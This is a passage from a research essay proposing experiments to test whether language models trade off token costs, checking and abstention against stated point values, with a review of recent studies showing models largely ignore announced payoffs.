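For re-checking, the softmax assumption leaves the most interesting quantity identifiable. Let a correct answer be worth $V$, let a check gain $g$ of a correct answer, and let it cost $c$. Then

$$P(\text{check})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Vg-c)/T}}$$

Researchers could vary $g$ by using problems with different error rates. The model would check half the time when $g=c/V$, the penalty for a check as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. They could find this point without knowing $T$. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a similar method for questions a model may decline, and finds the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

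A sloping curve does not prove that the model takes the penalty for checking into account, since a trained reflex to check when confidence is low would also produce one. Changing the penalty is a better test. If a correct answer earns one point and the penalty for each check rises by 0.01 points, the curve's halfway point should also rise by 0.01 if the model maximises points, but stay the same if it checks by reflex.

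The most closely related experiments suggest that the points a problem is worth have little effect on how many tokens current models use on it. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five self-hosted open-weight models and two DeepSeek-V4 models accessed through an API. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, a single token budget, and a stated number of points for each problem. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given. On the longest exams, the correlation between a problem's position and the tokens it received was −0.48, while the correlation between its points and its tokens was only 0.11. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort over more problems but did not direct it to those worth more points.

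Stronger models also allocate effort imperfectly. In *$R^3$-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six problems with a shared budget. They compared each model's score with the score from the best allocation calculated from its results on single problems. The calculated allocation did better in 71 of 72 comparisons, partly because it was chosen with hindsight. More tellingly, under a moderate token limit and without tools, splitting the budget equally beat the model's own allocation for three of six models.

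Experiments with stated penalties for errors have been just as hard to interpret. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 100. A model that maximises points should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the stated penalty hardly affected how often models abstained, and reports that raising the stated reward for abstaining also had little effect in open models.

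*I-CALM* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini responded more strongly to the reward for abstaining. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 points barely changed the share of its answers that were wrong (41.8% and 42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. A model that maximises points would never answer when abstaining earns 40 points and a right answer earns 1, but GPT-5 mini still answered some questions.

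None of this shows that the models' learned objectives give no weight to being right. A model may ignore announced points because its learned objective contains something else, it plans badly, or it cannot judge its own chances. Changing the payoffs during training avoids the first problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work in which a single model given the penalty as an input responded weakly to it, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties. But such training produces a new model, possibly with a new objective, so the results are better evidence of what training can instil than of what the original model was pursuing.

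A more direct experiment would keep the weights fixed and separately vary the penalty per token, the payoff for errors and the benefit of a check. To vary the benefit, researchers could insert errors into some answers and give the model trustworthy confirmation that others are correct. A model that keeps checking confirmed answers, however large the token penalty, is checking from habit. If it instead checks more when the benefit is larger and less when the penalty is larger, researchers could reasonably assume that it plans roughly rationally, and then estimate the penalty from its behaviour.
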